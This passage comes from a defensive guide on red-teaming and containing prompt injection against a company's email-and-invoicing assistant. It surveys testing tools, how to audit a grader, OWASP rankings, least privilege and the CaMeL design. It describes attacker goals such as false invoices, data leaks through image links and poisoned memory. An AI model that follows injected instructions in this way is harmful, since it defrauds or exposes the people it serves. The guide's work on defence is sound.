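To audit its grader, the email company needs to read cases marked as failures as well as successes. Suppose the grader checks 2,000 drafts for leaks and flags 40. Two people read all 40 and confirm 34. They also read 200 drafts chosen at random from the 1,960 that the grader passed, and find two leaks. If that 1% rate holds for all the passed drafts, the grader missed about 20 leaks, and the true total is about 54. This estimate is rough, because finding two leaks in 200 drafts is consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 70 missed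 leaks overall.

The reviewers should judge each draft separately, without knowing the grader's verdict. They could handle disagreements as STAR did. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. For the email company, the third person could be the accounts clerk.

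The company should also keep the score that guides its automated search separate from the check that determines whether an attack succeeded. In the tests of PIPETTE, a language model guided the search by scoring failed attempts, but only AgentDojo's own program determined whether an attack succeeded. If the language model had also judged success, a mistake could have ended a search before it found a real attack.

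### What the testing tools do

Free tools can do much of the repetitive work, but each leaves important parts of the test to the team.

| Tool | What it automates | What the team must add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| garak | Sends many known attacks to a model, scores the replies and saves a record | Attacks that go through the company's own emails, files and supplier records |
| PyRIT | Provides parts for sending, rewriting, repeating and scoring attacks, including long conversations | The attacker's goals, the scenarios and a suitable way to score them |
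| AgentDojo | Simulates agents doing office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, and checks whether the user's task and the attacker's were completed | The company's own tools and data, adaptive attacks and repeat attempts |
| promptfoo | Writes attacks from a description of the application, delivers them in several ways and has a model grade the results | A check of the grader, and evidence from the systems that the application can change |

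None of them can identify an entry point the company has forgotten or determine whether a leaked draft matters more than a missing invoice. They also need maintenance. CAISI's technical staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and extending the software before they could run the tests they wanted. They then published their improvements.

promptfoo, the tool in NVISO's demonstration, shows how much the settings matter. When NVISO switched on a strategy that kept revising its attacks, the corrected pass rate fell to 73.3%, or four successful attacks in place of two. A report that names the tool but not its settings therefore says little about how hard the test was.

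### What the report must contain

Feffer and colleagues criticised vague red teaming and proposed a bank of questions for each stage of an exercise. Before the exercise, the organisers should state which version of the system they will test, what protections it already has, which threat model and weakness they are investigating, how much risk they will accept, and who is on the team and why. During the exercise, they should record the testers' instructions, access, methods, time and computing power, and ask whether a real attacker would have similar resources. Afterwards, they should report the results and the full cost, justify anything they withhold, and name the person responsible for each repair.

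For the email assistant, the answers fit on a page or two.

| Subject | The company's entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Versions of the assistant and its model, the system prompt, the tools, the phrase list, the detector and its threshold |
| Attacker | An outside fraudster who knows the defence and can send email, attach files and register as a supplier |
| Limits set in advance | No false invoices, and leaks into drafts in at most one scenario |
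| Testers | A security tester, an accounts clerk and a developer, with two days each |
| Attempts per scenario | 100 runs of known attacks and up to 200 search attempts, with the defence off and on |
| Results | Successful attacks in six of 12 scenarios, of which three produced false invoices; 88 of 100 harmless tasks completed |
| Scoring | Two missed leaks in a random check of 200 drafts |
| Not tested | Misuse by staff, attacks hidden in images, and most attacks spread over several messages |
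| Next steps | Each repair, the person responsible for it and the date of the next test |

The false invoices mean the assistant has failed. The company could improve the detector, but requiring a person to approve each invoice would probably be quicker and more reliable.

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* makes a test like this part of a five-step process. The developer states its requirements, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The paper also recommends having third parties gather or review the evidence, and it comes with a short template. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. All three documents are for developers of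 leading models who want to stop users from misusing them, so the email company has to replace the malicious user with an outsider who sends email.

US guidance is also incomplete for this purpose. CAISI's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI says automated benchmarks can help organisations short of time, expertise or money, but can't meet every objective. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, proposes a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own aims, which is closer to what the email company needs. For analysing the results, NIST favours generalised linear mixed models in its AI 800-3 report. These models can account for differences in question difficulty and often measure uncertainty more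 precisely than current methods.

NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document on AI evaluation, excludes red teaming from its scope. A company could therefore follow official advice on benchmarks exactly and still have no adaptive attacks in its test.

### Testing again after a change

The company saves every successful attack and reruns them all after any change to the model, the system prompt, the tools, the phrase list or the detector. This takes a few hours and shows whether an old weakness has returned. The company also reruns the 100 harmless tasks, because a fix that stops more attacks may also block legitimate invoices.

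Old attacks can't show whether a change has opened a new weakness. He et al. acknowledge this limit in their work. They attacked each model, trained it on the results and stopped there, so they could have missed weaknesses that exist only in the retrained version. The email company therefore repeats the adaptive search after every significant change, and brings back human testers when it adds a tool or an entry point. It also hides some of the saved attacks from the developers, who might otherwise write a defence that stops only the saved attacks.

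The company schedules a full test every three months, even if it has changed nothing itself, because the provider may update the model without notice. NIST (2026) similarly argues for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, supported by a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

### Cost, and a minimum version

Most of the cost is staff time. The company's test involves at most about 7,700 runs of the assistant. In He and colleagues' experiments, a small model used about 18,000 tokens on an average office task, so 7,700 runs would use about 139 million tokens. At an invented price of $4 per million, they would cost roughly $550, or $1,100 if the attacking model and the grader cost as much again. Setting up the test system, attacking it and reviewing the results might take 20 working days, which at $600 a day is $12,000.

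Large adaptive tests can still be expensive. He and colleagues calculated that running both of their searches on all 420 AgentDojo tasks could take up to 209,160 runs for each defence. By choosing 40 tasks, they reduced this to 19,920, but they could no longer estimate the success rate across all the tasks. The email company faces the same choice, and if it has to reduce its test, it should cut the least harmful goals first.

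A small team could test only whether an attacker can get the assistant to enter a false invoice through emails, attachments or supplier records. For each of these entry points, the team could run ten known attacks five times each and give an automated search 100 attempts, both with and without the defence. That makes at most 900 runs, which would use about $65 of the assistant's tokens at the same price. Someone from outside the project could then spend a day attacking the system with full details of the defence, and the team could run 30 harmless emails to check whether the defence stops the assistant from doing legitimate work. All of this might take a week if the team already has a copy of the accounts system.

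Even a one-week test of an assistant that enters invoices needs a written threat model, a success criterion that someone can verify in the accounts system, a comparison with the defence off, and a record of every attempt. The report should state that the team didn't test for leaks or missing invoices. A team that can't spare a week for the test shouldn't let the assistant enter invoices without a person's approval.

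## Limiting the damage when an attack succeeds

The email company's phrase list and detector stopped most of the known attacks, but false invoices still reached the test accounts system in three scenarios. The developers can assume that some email will eventually fool the model, and build the rest of the software so that the model can do little harm when that happens. Retraining the detector on the emails that worked would not be enough, because the next fraudster would word the email differently.

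Security engineers call limiting the damage from a successful attack "containment". The assistant has four tools, which let it read the mailbox, save a draft, look up a supplier and enter an invoice. An attacker can word an email in endless ways, but the company can decide exactly what each tool will do. The filters can stay in place as a backup. Red Hat compares them to firewalls that block known attacks on websites but don't make an insecure website secure.

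### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, calls the opposite "excessive agency". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP gives three main causes: functions the task doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without approval.

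Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, gives the example of an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it. Similarly, the email assistant's developers meant it only to write drafts, but a ready-made mail connector may also let the model send them. A safer design keeps the mailbox password in a small ordinary program that gives the model a "save draft" function but no send function. The program should also use the employee's own access rights. If it used an account that could open every mailbox, one email to one employee could expose the whole company's mail.

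The assistant's access to the accounts system should be limited in the same way. It should be able to add an invoice, but not change a supplier's record or delete anything. The function for adding an invoice accepts a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a date. It doesn't accept a bank account number, because the accounts system takes that from its register of approved suppliers. If an email claims that a supplier has changed banks, the assistant has nowhere to enter the new account number, however the claim is worded. This also stops a change-of-bank attack spread over two emails, a kind of attack that the company's test barely covered.

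The protection depends on the register listing only genuine suppliers and their correct bank details. A fraudster can register as a supplier, so registration must not count as approval. An employee has to check each new supplier and each change of bank details by calling a phone number that didn't come from the person making the request.

A rule in the system prompt cannot replace these controls. The model processes a rule such as "Never enter an invoice above $10,000" alongside the attacker's text and may follow the attacker's text instead, whereas a limit in the accounts system applies whatever the model does. SC Media reports that OWASP advises against relying on hidden instructions as the only control on who may do what.

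### Private data, untrusted text and ways out

An outsider can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant can access private data, processes text the outsider wrote, and can send data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison named the combination the "lethal trifecta", and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* reports that OWASP recommends checking for it before launch.

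An email assistant can't do its job without the first two. It may still have the third even though it can't send mail, because data can leave in less obvious ways. OWASP (2024) describes a web page whose hidden instructions make a model add an image to its answer. To display the image, the user's software requests it from the attacker's server, and the web address in that request can contain private text. A draft with such an image could leak data when the employee opened it for review. The company had been willing to tolerate a leak into a draft because an employee reads every draft before sending it, but that is reasonable only if drafts and chat replies never load anything from outside.

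The trifecta is a test for data theft and doesn't cover fraud. An attacker can add a false invoice with only untrusted text and a tool that changes something, without private data or an outgoing message. Red Hat describes a broader rule from Tim Kellogg, who labels tools and agents by three risks: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. Under his rule, no agent should combine all three. The email assistant does, so the company would have to split it up. Even then, an agent with only untrusted input and the ability to add invoices could add a false one, so the company would still need the supplier register.

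Red Hat also describes a way to make the split, called type-directed privilege separation. One agent reads the emails but has no tools for taking action. It can only fill in a form whose fields accept a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A second agent has the tools and receives only the form. A planted paragraph doesn't fit in a date field, so it never reaches the agent that can act. In benchmarks, this greatly reduced successful injections and eliminated some kinds of indirect injection. But adding a free-text field for notes would let the planted paragraph through again.

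### CaMeL and the fixed plan

Developers can design a form for invoices because they know in advance what the assistant has to extract, but employees also make requests that nobody foresaw. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind introduced in March 2025, handles these by writing a new plan for each request before any model reads outside text.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to draft a note telling Maria, a colleague, when a supplier's order will arrive.

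1. The first model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the supplier's latest email, extract the delivery date, look up Maria's address in the staff directory, and save a draft.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time. For the extraction, it gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and must return a date.
3. The software labels each value with its source. The date came from an outsider and Maria's address came from the directory.
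4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the company's rules, such as a rule that an outsider may not choose who receives a private document.

The order of the steps is the program's control flow, and the values that pass through it are its data. If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction may completely fool the second model. But that model can still only return a wrong date, because it can't add a step to a plan that the first model has already written.

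A fixed plan isn't enough by itself, so CaMeL also labels the data. Suppose the employee asks the software to draft an email with a contract attached and to take the recipient's address from the supplier's latest email. An attacker who can write that email can supply a different address without changing the plan. The label shows that the address came from an outsider, so the software can stop and check with the employee.

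An assistant can't fully plan some requests in advance. If the employee says "do everything on Maria's list", the right steps depend on what the list contains. The assistant then has to ask the employee to approve steps as they come up, or refuse. In tests by He and colleagues, assistants completed fewer tasks with CaMeL even when nobody was attacking.

### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve every invoice would be the quickest fix for the email assistant, but it may become less effective over time. If the company receives 40 invoices a day and one in 5,000 is false, the clerk will see a false one about every 125 working days, after approving about 5,000 genuine ones. Few people would check the last of these as carefully as the first. At two minutes each, the checks would also take 80 minutes a day, much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

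Approval works better for the few actions that are unusual or hard to reverse. The company could ask for it when a supplier is new, when bank details change, or when an invoice doesn't match an order. If that produces three cases a day, the clerk can spend ten minutes on each and phone the supplier.

The clerk also needs information that the assistant didn't write. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* lists a risk from OWASP's separate ranking for AI agents, in which a person approves a harmful action because the agent controls what they see and they tend to trust automated systems. A fooled assistant could describe a false invoice as a routine monthly payment. The approval screen should therefore show the original invoice, the order and the registered bank account, each fetched directly from the system that holds it.

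### Which attacks become harmless

The table applies these controls to the fraudster's three goals from the company's test, and adds a fourth.

| Attacker's goal | Control outside the model | What a fooled assistant can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get money paid into the fraudster's account | The account number comes from the register, which the assistant can't change | Enter a wrong amount for an approved supplier |
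| Extract private data | The assistant can't send mail, and drafts load nothing from outside | Put private text in a draft that an employee then sends |
| Suppress a genuine invoice | The assistant can't delete mail, and a separate program lists invoices that nobody has entered | Delay the invoice until someone reads the list |
| Mislead an employee | None | Give a false summary of an email |

No wording, even one nobody has invented yet, can now achieve the first goal. A fooled assistant might make the company overpay a real supplier, but the fraudster would gain nothing. The third row needs a second program because permissions can only block actions, so they can't stop an email from persuading the assistant to skip an invoice.

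### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks of products built on large language models. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, recommends seven measures against prompt injection. They include least privilege, human approval of high-risk actions, adversarial testing, and filtering, which includes "string-checking" for forbidden content. A phrase list therefore implements only part of one measure, and OWASP gives little guidance on which of the seven matter most. It also doubts that any foolproof prevention exists.

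Most of the individual measures in the next edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August, were already in the 2025 edition. The main change is that containment now comes first. According to HackerDNA, OWASP starts the section on prompt injection by admitting that no reliable prevention exists. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP now considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes a blunter version: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

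OWASP also changed how it ranks the risks. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. Constantin (2026) reports that these incidents count for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for the other three quarters.

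Prompt injection stayed first, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption, which includes attacks that run up a company's computing bill, rose further, from tenth to sixth.

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the low counts could equally mean that attackers seldom try it or that victims don't notice. Victims may also not report it, since a company that pays a false invoice has little reason to file a vulnerability report. Prompt injection's first place therefore rests on the opinion of practitioners, many of whom work in the security industry. The evidence for excessive agency is better, because both the vote and the incident data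 support treating it as a serious problem.

The practitioners' ranking and the incident data differed most on misinformation, meaning wrong output that people or software act on. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, so it finished seventh. Containment limits the damage from misinformation even when there is no attacker. If payments can only go to a supplier's registered account, the money still goes there when the model misreads the supplier's bank details. A filter that looks for attacks would not catch this mistake.

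### Costs and gaps

The contained assistant is less useful. It can't update a supplier's bank details even when the change is genuine, so some suppliers will wait for a phone call before they get paid. Red Hat notes that agents sometimes do worse at their tasks when a form removes the context of the original text. Developers also have to design the forms for each application, so a company can't buy this protection ready-made. An attacker can still make the reading agent waste time and tokens.

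Containment helps much less when the harmful output is text. If a planted email makes the assistant falsely tell an employee that a contract has no penalty clause, the assistant has stayed within its permissions. A chatbot with no tools can still give a user instructions for making a weapon. For those cases, developers depend on training the model to refuse and on classifiers such as Anthropic's.

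People also make mistakes when they write permission rules. For example, a rule that lets the assistant address drafts to anyone already in an email thread also lets it address them to a fraudster who started the thread. Treating the assistant's long-term memory as trusted is a similar mistake, because an attacker's text becomes trusted as soon as the assistant saves it there. Respan points out that an injection saved to long-term memory affects every later session that reads it.

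A more basic error is to leave a component out of the permission rules. Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, argues that a company can't limit the permissions of AI components it doesn't know it has, and that few large companies have a reliable inventory of them. Mend.io sells software that produces such inventories, but the argument also applies to a single assistant. If a developer adds a calendar tool and nobody updates the rules, an attacker may be able to trick the assistant into sending private text to a stranger in a meeting invitation.

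### Testing the permissions

The company can check most of these controls without writing any attacks. OWASP's 2025 edition recommended treating the model as an untrusted user when testing access controls. A tester at the email company can take the model's place and use the assistant's own functions and passwords to try each forbidden action: sending a message, changing a bank account, deleting an email, entering an invoice for an unapproved supplier. If the accounts system rejects that invoice, no email can get the assistant to enter it through the same function. HackerDNA similarly counts it as a flaw if a read-only feature has a password that allows changes, even before the tester sends any attacks.

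This kind of evidence is stronger than a series of failed attacks, which is evidence only about attacks similar to those tested. A permission check returns the same result for the same request every time, no matter who wrote the email that led to it. Testing eight forbidden actions through each of the four tools takes 32 checks, which a program can rerun in seconds after every change.

The checks can still miss a bug that only certain values trigger. Testers should try supplier numbers with extra spaces, negative amounts, and a supplier that the company suspended that morning. A program can generate 100,000 such invoices and confirm that the accounts system rejects every one from an unapproved supplier. Testers should then read the code that enforces the rule, because 100,000 invoices don't cover every possible input.

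Adversarial testing is still necessary for everything the rules permit. A skilled attacker might split one large invoice into five that each fall below the approval limit, or send data out through a channel that nobody has listed. The company also has to use varied, adaptive attacks to test for misleading summaries and leaks into drafts, because an attack's wording still affects whether it can cause them.

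The clerk needs testing too. The company could mix 20 false invoices into several months of genuine ones, with a safeguard that prevents payment of the false ones, and count how many the clerk approves. If the clerk approved three, the miss rate would be 15%, and the company could change the approval screen or send the clerk fewer cases.
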